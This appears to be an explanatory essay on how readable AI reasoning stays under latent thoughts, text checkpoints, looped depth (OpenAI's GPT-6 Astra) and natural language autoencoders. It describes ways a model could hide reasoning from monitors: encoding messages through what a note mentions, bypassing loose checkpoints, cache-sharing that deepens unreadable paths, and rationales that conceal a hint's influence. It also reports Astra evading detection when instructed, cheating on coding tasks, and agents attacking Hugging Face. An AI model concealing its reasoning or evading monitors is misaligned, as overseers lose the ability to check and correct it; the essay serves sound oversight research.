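Compared with a written chain of thought, this system uses 11% less computation on Blocksworld but loses 8 points of accuracy, which is a poor trade-off for a developer who wants readable reasoning. Larger savings would have to come from writing less often. If each sentence takes about the same computation to write and reread, that is (52.26 − 28.57)/9.1 = 2.6 GFLOPs per sentence, and writing only every third sentence would bring the total to about 36 GFLOPs. Hwang and colleagues suggest writing text at "critical junctures" as future work, but they didn't test it.

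They tried to reduce the compute needed for the text itself by attaching the smallest GPT-2's encoder and decoder to a medium-sized latent model. The combined model scored 42.2% on GSM8K, compared with 47.7% for a medium GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning. All their models have fewer than a billion parameters, and they noticed that larger ones were harder to adapt.

Text also makes the reasoning more robust. When Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors, accuracy fell faster in the continuous mode, because errors built up from step to step. A slightly changed vector often still decodes to the same sentence, and rereading that sentence removes the error. For the same reason, a checkpoint removes any hidden content that doesn't affect the wording.

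### Sentences from the middle of a step

The same decoder can read the latent model's lower layers. Hwang and colleagues call this tool SentenceLens, which works like the logit lens but prints whole sentences. In the discretised mode, the text from the last layer is the checkpoint itself, while everything else SentenceLens prints is a translation of the model's hidden states.

One question asks why someone who is hungry would go fishing, with "have fun" and "catching fish" among the options. When GPT-2 Large ran in the continuous mode, its final-layer vectors decoded to sentences about needing sustenance, then about fishing as an outdoor activity, and then about people fishing for fun. A reader of those sentences would have predicted "have fun", but the model answered "catching fish". During the fourth step, some lower layers decoded to a sentence about catching fish as a direct source of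 food, which explains the answer better than anything in the final layer.

When a model was asked why people take a bus to work, SentenceLens printed a sentence about commuting at layer 20, before the model had finished its first step. The model's eventual answer was "commute". Hwang and colleagues suggest that such early answers could be used to reduce computation. Early answers could also mean that the later sentences an overseer reads played no part in the decision.

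GPT-4o rated most of the decoded reasoning above 3 out of 5, but below the reasoning of a model trained to write it out, with the largest gap in logical soundness. Hwang and colleagues didn't test whether editing a sentence would change the answer to match, though this would be easy in the discretised mode. The test matters because the latent model still has access to the question and could answer from that alone.

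### Strict and loose checkpoints

A checkpoint is strict if the program keeps only the text, and loose if later steps can still attend to hidden vectors from before the checkpoint.

With ordinary token output, a model can carry forward information that isn't in its text. After it writes "3\*400=1200", attention uses the vectors each layer computed at those positions, not the characters themselves. These vectors, which programs usually keep in a key-value cache, may hold things the model never wrote, such as a second candidate for the next step or a suggestion from the user.

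This leak is limited in a standard model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe hidden information as moving "up" through the layers and "right" to later tokens. It can return "down" to the bottom layer only as a written token, so a calculation that bypasses the text can never be longer than one pass through the layers.

Continuous thoughts also carry information from the model's top layer back to its bottom layer, which makes a loose checkpoint much weaker. If a model thinks for five steps, writes a note and thinks for five more, the later thoughts can attend directly to the earlier ones, bypassing the note. To prevent this, a strict checkpoint has to delete the vectors for both the thoughts and the note, then have the model reread the note. The model computed the note's original vectors while attending to the thoughts, so they can hold information missing from its text.

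Hwang and colleagues' discretised mode comes close to this, because the encoder reads each sentence as plain text. The latent model keeps its own vectors for earlier sentences, but it computed them from inputs that had already passed through text, so they can't build on one another from step to step. By contrast, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model with a persistent memory made of vectors has no bound on its opaque depth, because any amount of hidden computation could have gone into the memory's contents.

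### How often to write

Suppose the 16-layer model used earlier needs 20 continuous thoughts to solve a problem. It writes an eight-token note after every k thoughts and answers from the last note. Each block of k thoughts needs k + 1 passes to reach the first word of its note, so with strict checkpoints the opaque depth is 16(k + 1).

| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 20 | 4 | 1 |
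| Opaque depth, strict | 32 | 96 | 336 |
| Opaque depth, loose | 336 | 336 | 336 |
| Tokens of text | 160 | 32 | 8 |
| Passes for thoughts and notes | 180 | 52 | 28 |
| Most bits passed on through text | 2,720 | 544 | 136 |
| The same, per thought | 136 | 27 | 7 |

The bits assume the maximum of 17 per token. The passes leave out the cost of rereading each note.

With loose checkpoints, writing notes more often doesn't change the depth of unreadable reasoning, because an unreadable path can still run through all 20 thoughts through attention. If a developer added 20 notes without clearing the old vectors, the model would generate 160 tokens for the notes and could still do all its reasoning in unreadable vectors.

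With strict checkpoints, k = 5 looks like a reasonable compromise in this example. It takes less than a third as many passes as k = 1 and keeps the depth under 100 layers. But each note has to summarise five thoughts, and the model loses whatever the note leaves out. Longer notes would help, but to pass on 136 bits per thought with k = 20, the single note would need 160 tokens, as many as the 20 short notes at k = 1 combined, and the depth would still be 336 layers.

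How much a note must contain depends on the task. One number is enough to finish John's problem, but a model comparing several plans at once would have to write them all down or drop some.

### A model that takes notes

Strict checkpoints increase a model's incentive to turn its text into a private code for the hidden state. An informal proposal for a "note-taker" is meant to prevent this in a system that models the world and acts in it, such as one that guards a diamond in a vault. At each training step, with some probability, the system must encode its whole internal state as text. The program manipulates the text, a decoder rebuilds the state from the result, and everything else is thrown away.

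The proposal has four main ways of making the notes mean what they appear to mean:

- **Mapping bits to likely text.** The system outputs a string of bits, and a fixed function converts common strings into likely sentences. The notes therefore look like human writing from the start.
- **Paraphrasing.** A separate language model, the "Synonymizer", replaces each note with a random one that a person would judge to mean the same. Information hidden in word choice or punctuation gets lost, so it pays to store information in the meaning. Human paraphrasers would do some of this work, to stop the system from exploiting the Synonymizer's quirks.
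- **Adding true information.** Trainers switch off a sensor and put what it would have shown into the note. With the camera off, the note might say that the door is open. The system does well only if it reads those words as a person would.
- **Rejecting irrelevant text.** The Synonymizer replaces anything unrelated to the task with one fixed sentence. Otherwise the system could use a remark about the weather to mean that the diamond had gone.

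Paraphrasing is probably the strongest of these safeguards, but a system can still send a message through its choice of what to mention. It could describe the door before the window whenever the diamond was missing, or mention the door only then. Both sentences would be true, relevant and easy to paraphrase. The proposal acknowledges this risk, along with the possibility that a note would fail to describe an event unlike any in training.

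After training, the system would also keep writing notes but would no longer have to reason through them, so the notes would be a translation of its hidden reasoning. An overseer would be relying on a habit the system formed during training, when its reasoning did depend on the notes.

Sheffield and colleagues would be unlikely to count the notes as readable. Their standard excludes text that training has strongly optimised to encode hidden states. It also excludes text that gradients pass back through, which lets the training signal from later layers change how the model writes. The notes would fail on both counts, because the proposal envisages training through the paraphraser and suggests making the rebuilt state as similar as possible to the original. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because no gradient passes through the choice of a token. Hwang and colleagues'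 system also avoids it, because their latent model learns from reference sentences rather than its own decoded text.

The proposal reports no experiments, so whether the safeguards would be enough is unknown.

### Widening the text channel

Another response to the bottleneck is to let more text through it. The forum post *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* argues that developers can get more bandwidth without replacing language with neuralese, a common name on AI forums for reasoning in vectors. It suggests giving each output vector to a light decoder that writes several tokens, or even a sentence, and then encoding that text as the next input. Hwang and colleagues' discretised mode has much the same form.

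Other forum contributors have proposed variants. In one, the main model writes a token, and a small model reads the main model's hidden vectors and writes the next five. Reinforcement learning would train the main model to encode instructions for the small one in those vectors. Six tokens can carry about 102 bits, a tiny fraction of a 65,536-bit vector. In another, a few hundred numbers in each layer encode a word, and the words from all the layers form a memo that a second model paraphrases before the next step. Training would make the memo resemble text on the same subject, but that wouldn't ensure that it describes the computation.

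Commenters on the post objected that a model that emits several words at once might develop a language of its own, because people have never written in parallel groups of words. The post's author replied that a decoder writing one word after another would produce ordinary sentences. This answers the objection for the variant that writes sentences, but not for the others.

The other objection is that bandwidth may not be the problem. A commenter's simple tests suggested that chains of thought are more predictable than other model output, so they carry fewer bits per token than they could. Meaningless filler tokens can also improve answers, which suggests that models sometimes benefit more from extra passes than from extra content. If so, more bandwidth would help little. Neither point is conclusive, since a model might benefit from both more passes and more bandwidth.

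Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a working model that passes on many tokens at once. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that it starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, but usually 12 to 16. Between revisions, it passes on both the tokens and a vector for each position, which is the average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

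If nobody can read those vectors, the upper bound on the model's opaque depth is 608,016, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. To find out how much of the vectors the model needs, Engels and colleagues kept only the eight likeliest tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, and flattened the rest. Neither change reduced performance on their tests of coding, mathematics and science. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, even in the first revisions. If these tokens count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

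This is the best evidence so far that a wide channel can stay close to language, but the restricted vectors still carry the tokens' probabilities and blend several embeddings into one. Sheffield and colleagues don't count sums of token embeddings as readable, because a model never receives such inputs while it is trained to predict text. By their standard, the larger figure would probably still apply.

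Reading the final text also isn't enough to follow the reasoning. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which "Gold" had to replace a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and then overwrote it, so a digit the answer depended on never appeared in the final text. When they asked it to give the answer first and say how many squares lie between 400 and 800, it wrote 9, filled in the reasoning after it, and then changed the answer to 8.

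In tests, a monitor detected various behaviours about as well from DiffusionGemma's responses as from Gemma 4's. But DiffusionGemma writes long responses in 256-token canvases, and each new canvas starts from finished text, with the vectors reset to zero. This effectively imposes a strict checkpoint every 256 tokens, which may explain much of the result.

### Systems that switch by themselves

Several recent systems alternate between latent and written reasoning at no fixed interval. Their developers designed the switching to save tokens or improve accuracy, not to checkpoint the reasoning, although the result looks similar.

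*SwiReasoning* (2025) switches an existing model between latent reasoning and writing text according to the model's confidence, with no extra training. It measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), which is high when the model is unsure. For example, H is about 0.33 when two options have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 0.69 when each has 50%. The model enters latent mode to explore when entropy rises above a reference level, and returns to writing when entropy falls.

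This is nearly the opposite of what an overseer needs, because the model writes text once it has more or less decided but not while it is weighing alternatives, which may include whether to follow a hint or skip a test.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose when to use latent mode. Their system, Switch, writes one special token to enter latent mode and another to leave it. It learned where to place these tokens by training on solutions in which they marked high-entropy passages. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers, well-formed markers and using latent mode when the answer was right.

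On MATH-500, Switch scored 79.3% with 1,721 visible tokens per problem, while the same base model, trained to write everything out, scored 80.6% with 2,079. On GSM8K, Switch scored 89.2% with 1,608 tokens, and the written-out version scored 88.6% with 1,819. Switch therefore wrote 17% less visible text on MATH-500 and 12% less on GSM8K, before counting its latent passes. The MATH-500 comparison is uncertain because Yang and colleagues also give 79.3% as the model's accuracy on only the problems where it used latent mode, and 72.6% as the overall score of their default version.

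Switch's correct answers seem to depend mostly on the written part. Yang and colleagues interfered with the latent vectors on problems that Switch had solved using latent mode. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when they replaced the vectors with zeros, to 81.0% when they skipped the latent steps, and only to 90.5% when they substituted noise of the same size. They conclude that the latent steps perform specific and important computation. The noise result is evidence against this, and the drop with zeros may only reflect an unfamiliar input. All these figures are multiples of 1/21, so the set of problems may have been very small.

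The markers are somewhat useful for oversight because they show exactly where the model stopped writing, and a developer can block them or examine the vectors between them. But the text that follows the hidden steps is a loose checkpoint at best, because the model continues the solution without summarising those steps and can still attend to their vectors.

*LaTER* (2026) runs all its latent steps first, then writes a chain of thought that reuses their cached vectors. A fixed number of latent steps proved brittle, so another version decides when to stop based on how the model's hidden states change. The program can print the most likely token for each latent step, but only for diagnosis. The written part may look like a complete argument even if the model reached its conclusion before writing the first word.

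*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies switching to agents, which act over many turns, for instance by running commands. The agent uses latent mode for routine decisions and writes out its reasoning on harder turns. Training rewards latent mode only if the task still succeeds. This arrangement is closer to what an overseer might choose, since the difficult decisions come with text and every turn ends in a visible action. But some easy decisions also matter, such as whether to delete a file, and an agent that had learned to save effort would have an incentive to make them without writing anything down.

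## GPT-6 Astra: extra loops between written tokens

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth to make each pass longer, up to a limit set by the developer, while still writing a token after every pass. A model with text checkpoints instead takes several steps in vectors before it writes anything. The reported design is a hybrid, in which the model does more of its reasoning in vectors than an ordinary model does but still has to write a chain of thought for anything that takes more steps than one pass allows.

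A model with four layers normally passes the vector for the latest token through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the output layer turns the result into the next token. In a looped version, the output of layer 3 goes back into layer 2 before moving on to layer 4. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the vector goes through the loop three times, following the route 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model still has only four layers' worth of weights, but it does eight layers of processing before writing a token. The depth is a + b × n + c, where a, b and c are the numbers of layers before, inside and after the loop, and n is the number of passes through it. In this example, the depth is 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 8.

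In the problem about John's books, a model like this might compute 1200 on its first pass through the loop and 60 on its second, then write only "60". A model with continuous thoughts could do the same, but each thought would take up a new position in the sequence. A loop stays at one position and leaves no gap in the text, so a reader can't tell from the transcript how many passes the model made.

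The depth varies widely among existing open models. The layouts below come from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Trips | Depth per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer example | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0, 22, 0 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 0, 48, 0 | 4 | 192 |
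| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 36 |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 64 | 260 |

Looping reduces the memory needed for weights, but not the computation. Running Nanbeige's 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers, with roughly half the weights in that part of the model. The key-value cache doesn't shrink either, because each layer computes different vectors on each pass and the program has to store both sets.

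The number of trips can also vary from token to token, which lets the model use more computation on the harder parts of a text. Universal Transformers, from 2018, adds a "halting probability" to a running total after each trip and stops when the total passes a threshold. Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, uses a small router to set the number of trips for each token.

### Decoding Huginn's loops

Huginn is an open research model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its developers picked the number of loops at random during training so that users can choose the number when they run the model. In each loop, the four repeating layers receive both the previous loop's result and the output of the first two layers, so information from the original input remains available.

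Training with random loop counts should make the model easier to decode. Since training might stop the loop after any trip, the last two layers must turn the state into a sensible next token after five trips as well as after thirty. A reader can therefore stop the loop early and see what the model would have written. One way to run Huginn already relies on this: after each trip, the program compares the next-token probabilities with the previous ones and stops looping once they barely change.

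But a prediction can improve with each trip even if the trips aren't a series of reasoning steps. In John's problem, successive trips might decode to "50", "60" and "60", which would show the model settling on an answer but not how it got there. If they decoded to "1200" and then "60", they would look much more like a chain of thought.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (2025) looked for the second pattern as Huginn worked on arithmetic problems. It used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which sends the hidden vector through the model's last layers before reading it. At each point in the loop, it tracked how high the intermediate and final results ranked among the possible tokens. It found only limited evidence of a readable sequence of steps. The readings also changed sharply from one layer of the loop to the next, and the two lenses often disagreed, so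 an overseer would have to know in advance which layer and lens to trust.

The same paper found that extra loops improved Huginn's results only slightly and left it far behind models that write their steps out. Raschka reports that Huginn's developers found larger benefits. In their tests, going beyond eight loops improved results on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but not on HellaSwag, which tests everyday knowledge. One possible explanation is that looping does more to improve the steps Huginn writes than to replace them.

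Some people who have worked with Huginn are more hopeful about reading it. In comments on the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, one reader argues that looping forces the model to keep its intermediate states close to something it could output immediately. Another reached the same view after experimenting with Huginn, at least for models where the looped part is shallow. These are informal impressions, but they are compatible with the negative result, because a state can be close to words and still show only the model's current guess.

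### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The source said the technique improved the model's performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. The report added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but that people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

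Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly about four hours later. He wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September with a long safety report.

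In his reply, Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, treats the looping as fact and reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

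| Claim | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | One unnamed source; OpenAI has not denied it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | OpenAI researchers, as reported by Kahn |
| Depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in public |
| Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor | OpenAI, in its safety report |
| Architecture did not cause this | Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers |

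The factor of two is imprecise because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten guesses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, purely for illustration. Pachocki also didn't explain whether he was counting layers or simple operations, or whether he meant the deepest path through the model or a typical one. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

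### Are loops worse than more layers?

Astral Codex Ten spells out an argument implicit in Pachocki's reply. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and hardly anyone objected. Suppose working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model that can do only 100 at a time has to write down its progress along the way, and a monitor may catch it. The chance of catching it depends on how many layers the model can use between written tokens, regardless of whether they are new or repeated.

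This is right about opaque depth. The table shows the minimum number of tokens of progress the model would have to write if GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra had 240, the most a factor of two allows.

| Layers between tokens | Passes for 1,000 layers | Tokens written before the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9 | 8 |
| 240 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling a model's depth halves the number of times it has to write, whether the developer adds loops or new layers. So the argument also counts against ordinary deep models, and it gives no reason to think that either method is harmless.

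The comparison also assumes that a developer who gave up loops would build an equally deep model without them, which isn't obvious. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that compares looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of weights and cache size. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice and use narrower vectors to offset the extra computation. They needed about 7% to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality. But running half the layers twice makes a model 1.5 times as deep, so a developer who wanted the best model for the money would end up with more opaque depth once looping was available.

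In experiments that Raschka summarises, reusing layers made a model better at multi-step mathematics problems but barely changed how much information it could store. Adding layers would improve both. Loops therefore mainly improve sequential reasoning, the kind normally visible in a chain of thought.

Astral Codex Ten, however, expects loops to add much less to overall ability than new layers do. It asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to estimate the gain from doubling a model's layers by each method, measured in generations such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Claude Fable estimated 0.03 generations for loops and 0.25 for new layers. These are a language model's guesses, so they carry little weight, but it is plausible that new layers add more because they can hold new knowledge.

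The most serious difference is how easily a developer could increase the number of loops. The operator of a model like Huginn can go from 8 loops to 64 by changing a setting, whereas nobody can quickly double the layers of a finished model. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed OpenAI's openness about Astra's depth but warned that the model might have a "dial" that is set low for now. He wants to know whether OpenAI could make Astra much deeper, and better, with little or no extra training. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research similarly fears that OpenAI could now increase the depth so much that the chain of thought would become useless for monitoring.

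How far the number of loops can be adjusted depends on how OpenAI trained the model. Huginn can use many loops because it was trained with many. Nanbeige's developers always used two in training, and found that a third brought small gains but made training slower and less stable. Each loop also takes as much computation as new layers would, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between more loops per token and more written tokens. Astral Codex Ten gives another reason why no model yet loops until it has solved the problem: models learn to reason largely by imitating human writing, and there are no human examples of reasoning in vectors to imitate. These obstacles make a sudden jump to hundreds of loops unlikely, but they wouldn't prevent a gradual increase from one model to the next.

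Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried mainly about such an increase and about other companies copying the technique, rather than about Astra itself. One of them, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

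### How much monitorability fell

Whatever its architecture, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states this, and the longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the tests.

In the main set, Astra performs a task and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests fall into three groups:

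- In some, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced Astra's answer.
- In others, only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took.
- The rest concern a property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a programming task.

The monitor is given the chain of thought alone, Astra's actions and outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI scores it with g-mean², the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

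Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra, while those that saw only actions and outputs did better. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence, including a larger number that are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when the two models wrote equally long chains of thought, and in three environments it largely closed once the chains were long enough.

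Two environments are more worrying because the gap remained. One involves destructive actions, and the other involves health questions that include a patient's opinion. The added material shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that material. A model fails in the same way when it answers 60 because the user suggested it and then writes out a tidy calculation.

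The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics without any written reasoning. Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, meaning that it correctly solves half of the problems that take a person that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* uses a measure of this kind and explains another weakness. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated how long a typical entrant in a US school mathematics competition would need for the problems, and nobody timed people solving them. The times are therefore rough, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures.

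An independent test also found a jump, though a smaller one. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, used a prompt to stop Astra from reasoning in text and checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. The institute's figures imply a ratio of more than eight to GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination might explain part of the difference, but both tests suggest that Astra can solve considerably harder problems without written reasoning.

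Astra's written chain of thought is mostly intelligible. The institute found it more compressed than in earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though some would probably make sense in context. OpenAI also reports that Astra follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, far more often. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide parts of it. Astra avoided detection more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that told it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could disguise long reasoning as unrelated text.

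People outside OpenAI have even less information, because the company shows users summaries of the reasoning instead of the original. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

### Whether the loops are to blame

OpenAI says that the extra loops aren't why its models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, so some training pressure may reach the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better initial training has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI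 says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, also attributes the decline to greater intelligence rather than architecture.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That claim doesn't cover the whole fall in monitorability or the longer time horizon without written reasoning.

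Some evidence supports OpenAI's view. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, while the architecture presumably stayed the same, so the loops can't be the whole explanation. Raschka adds that better models have always tended to write less. They make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to correct in writing. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to get similar results, and few people would call Sol opaque for that reason.

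Neither point rules out that the loops contributed. Reinforcement learning did not increase earlier OpenAI models' control over their chain of thought in this way, so something about Astra made it respond differently, possibly its architecture. OpenAI also finds that this control correlates with the ability to do without a chain of thought. Extra depth is an obvious way to increase that ability. If it did so in Astra, it could have weakened monitoring indirectly, through the third of Pachocki's causes.

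Critics are also suspicious because Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is well above the trend across earlier OpenAI models. Some doubt that a general gain in intelligence explains the whole jump. Greenblatt asks OpenAI to say whether Astra made an unusually large jump in opaque reasoning. If it did, the stated depth is less reassuring than it seems.

But the jump doesn't show that the depth figure is wrong. A horizon seven times GPT-4's, with at most twice the depth, would be surprising only if every extra minute of human work needed extra layers. A strong student might see at once that 3 × 400/20 is 3 × 20, while a weaker one does the multiplication first. If better training has taught Astra more such shortcuts, it can solve longer problems in the same number of steps. The independent test is therefore only weak evidence that Astra is deeper than Pachocki says, though it is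 good evidence that depth poorly predicts what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Research on small models doesn't settle the matter. The Full-bandwidth Transformer, which feeds its top hidden state back into the next token's input, wrote shorter reasoning on math problems without losing accuracy. According to Raschka, this effect disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would also shorten the reasoning.

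The most direct test would be to train two versions of a model that differ only in their loops and run the monitoring tests on both. If Astra can run with different numbers of loops, OpenAI could also vary that number in the finished model and see whether the chain of thought gets shorter or less informative. The system card includes neither comparison. Without one, OpenAI's view is a reasonable judgement by people who know the details, but others can't check the evidence behind it.

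If OpenAI is right, the outlook for monitoring is worse, because removing the loops wouldn't restore the lost monitorability. A limit on depth prevents only the decline that comes from extra depth, and a model could still become harder to monitor as it does more with the same number of layers.

### What a limit on depth would have to cover

A limit is still useful, and it could be based on the measure of opaque depth that Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking. They find that this measure separates today's models, even much larger versions of them, from scaled-up versions of the Full-bandwidth Transformer. The measure counts operations, so a developer couldn't stay under the limit by packing more computation into each layer.

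The limit would have to apply to the maximum number of loops, not the average. If a router sends most tokens through the loop once and a few through it 50 times, the average may stay low while the hardest and perhaps most important decisions get the deepest hidden computation. The limit would also have to cover what the model could do after minor retraining, or Greenblatt's dial would remain.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* concerns a less obvious loophole, the cache. When a looped model keeps a separate cache for each trip, a token on its first trip can read only what earlier tokens computed on their first trips. Third-trip results can reach a later token's first trip only as written text. To save memory, a developer might keep only the last trip's entries and let every trip read them. A later token could then continue the calculation on its first trip from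 where an earlier token's third trip ended.

In the four-layer example, each new token would add four layers to the longest unreadable path. After T tokens, that path would be 8 + 4 × (T − 1) layers deep, or 404 layers after 100 tokens, even though no single pass is deeper than eight. The model would still write tokens at the usual rate, but they would be weak checkpoints because it could bypass them. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between their two passes and got a worse model, so they released the version with separate caches. OpenAI hasn't published how Astra handles its cache. Pachocki's figure would not rule out this growth in depth if it describes one pass and not the longest path through a whole response.

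No company currently has to observe such a limit. OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI doesn't define this limit. Even when OpenAI does define it, the limit might not restrict depth, because it concerns monitoring as a whole.

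In the days after the report on Astra, several OpenAI researchers called on the leading laboratories to commit jointly to avoiding models that reason mainly in vectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard. None of them proposed a numerical limit on depth. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety requirements, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. An auditor with access to the model could count its layers and loops, check the cache and run the monitoring tests at several settings. The public knows only how Astra's depth compares, as a ratio, with that of an older model, whose depth is also secret.

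## Natural language autoencoders: translating any hidden state into prose

Limiting depth restricts how much a model can compute between written tokens, but it doesn't make that computation readable. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that learn to translate another model's hidden vectors into ordinary prose. Building one requires no change to the model under study, so in principle it could work on a standard model, a looped model or one with continuous thoughts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

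SIM-CoT's decoder learned from written solution steps, but nobody has a correct translation for most hidden vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether a second model could rebuild the vector from its description alone, which should be possible if the description captures what is in the vector.

### From a vector to words and back

One round of training goes like this:

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads some text. The program saves the hidden vector h from one layer at one token and rescales it to a length of 1. The layer is usually somewhere past the middle of the stack.
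2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt with h in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation, z, of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z and outputs its own vector, ĥ. It never receives h or the original text.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors.

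The reconstructor can learn directly from this error. No gradient passes through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several explanations of each vector, and training makes the ones that lead to the smallest errors more likely.

Plain copies of the target model fail at this because the verbaliser, which has never received a middle-layer vector as input, writes nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both models a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the lists. An NLA's first explanations therefore imitate guesses that another model made from the text alone.

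A penalty in the verbaliser's reward keeps it close to this starting point. The reward has roughly this form:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL(current verbaliser, warm-start verbaliser)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two verbalisers' word probabilities, and β is a weight. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01 when they trained NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B. Without some restraint, the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The penalty keeps explanations similar in style to the warm-start lists, but it doesn't measure whether they are true.

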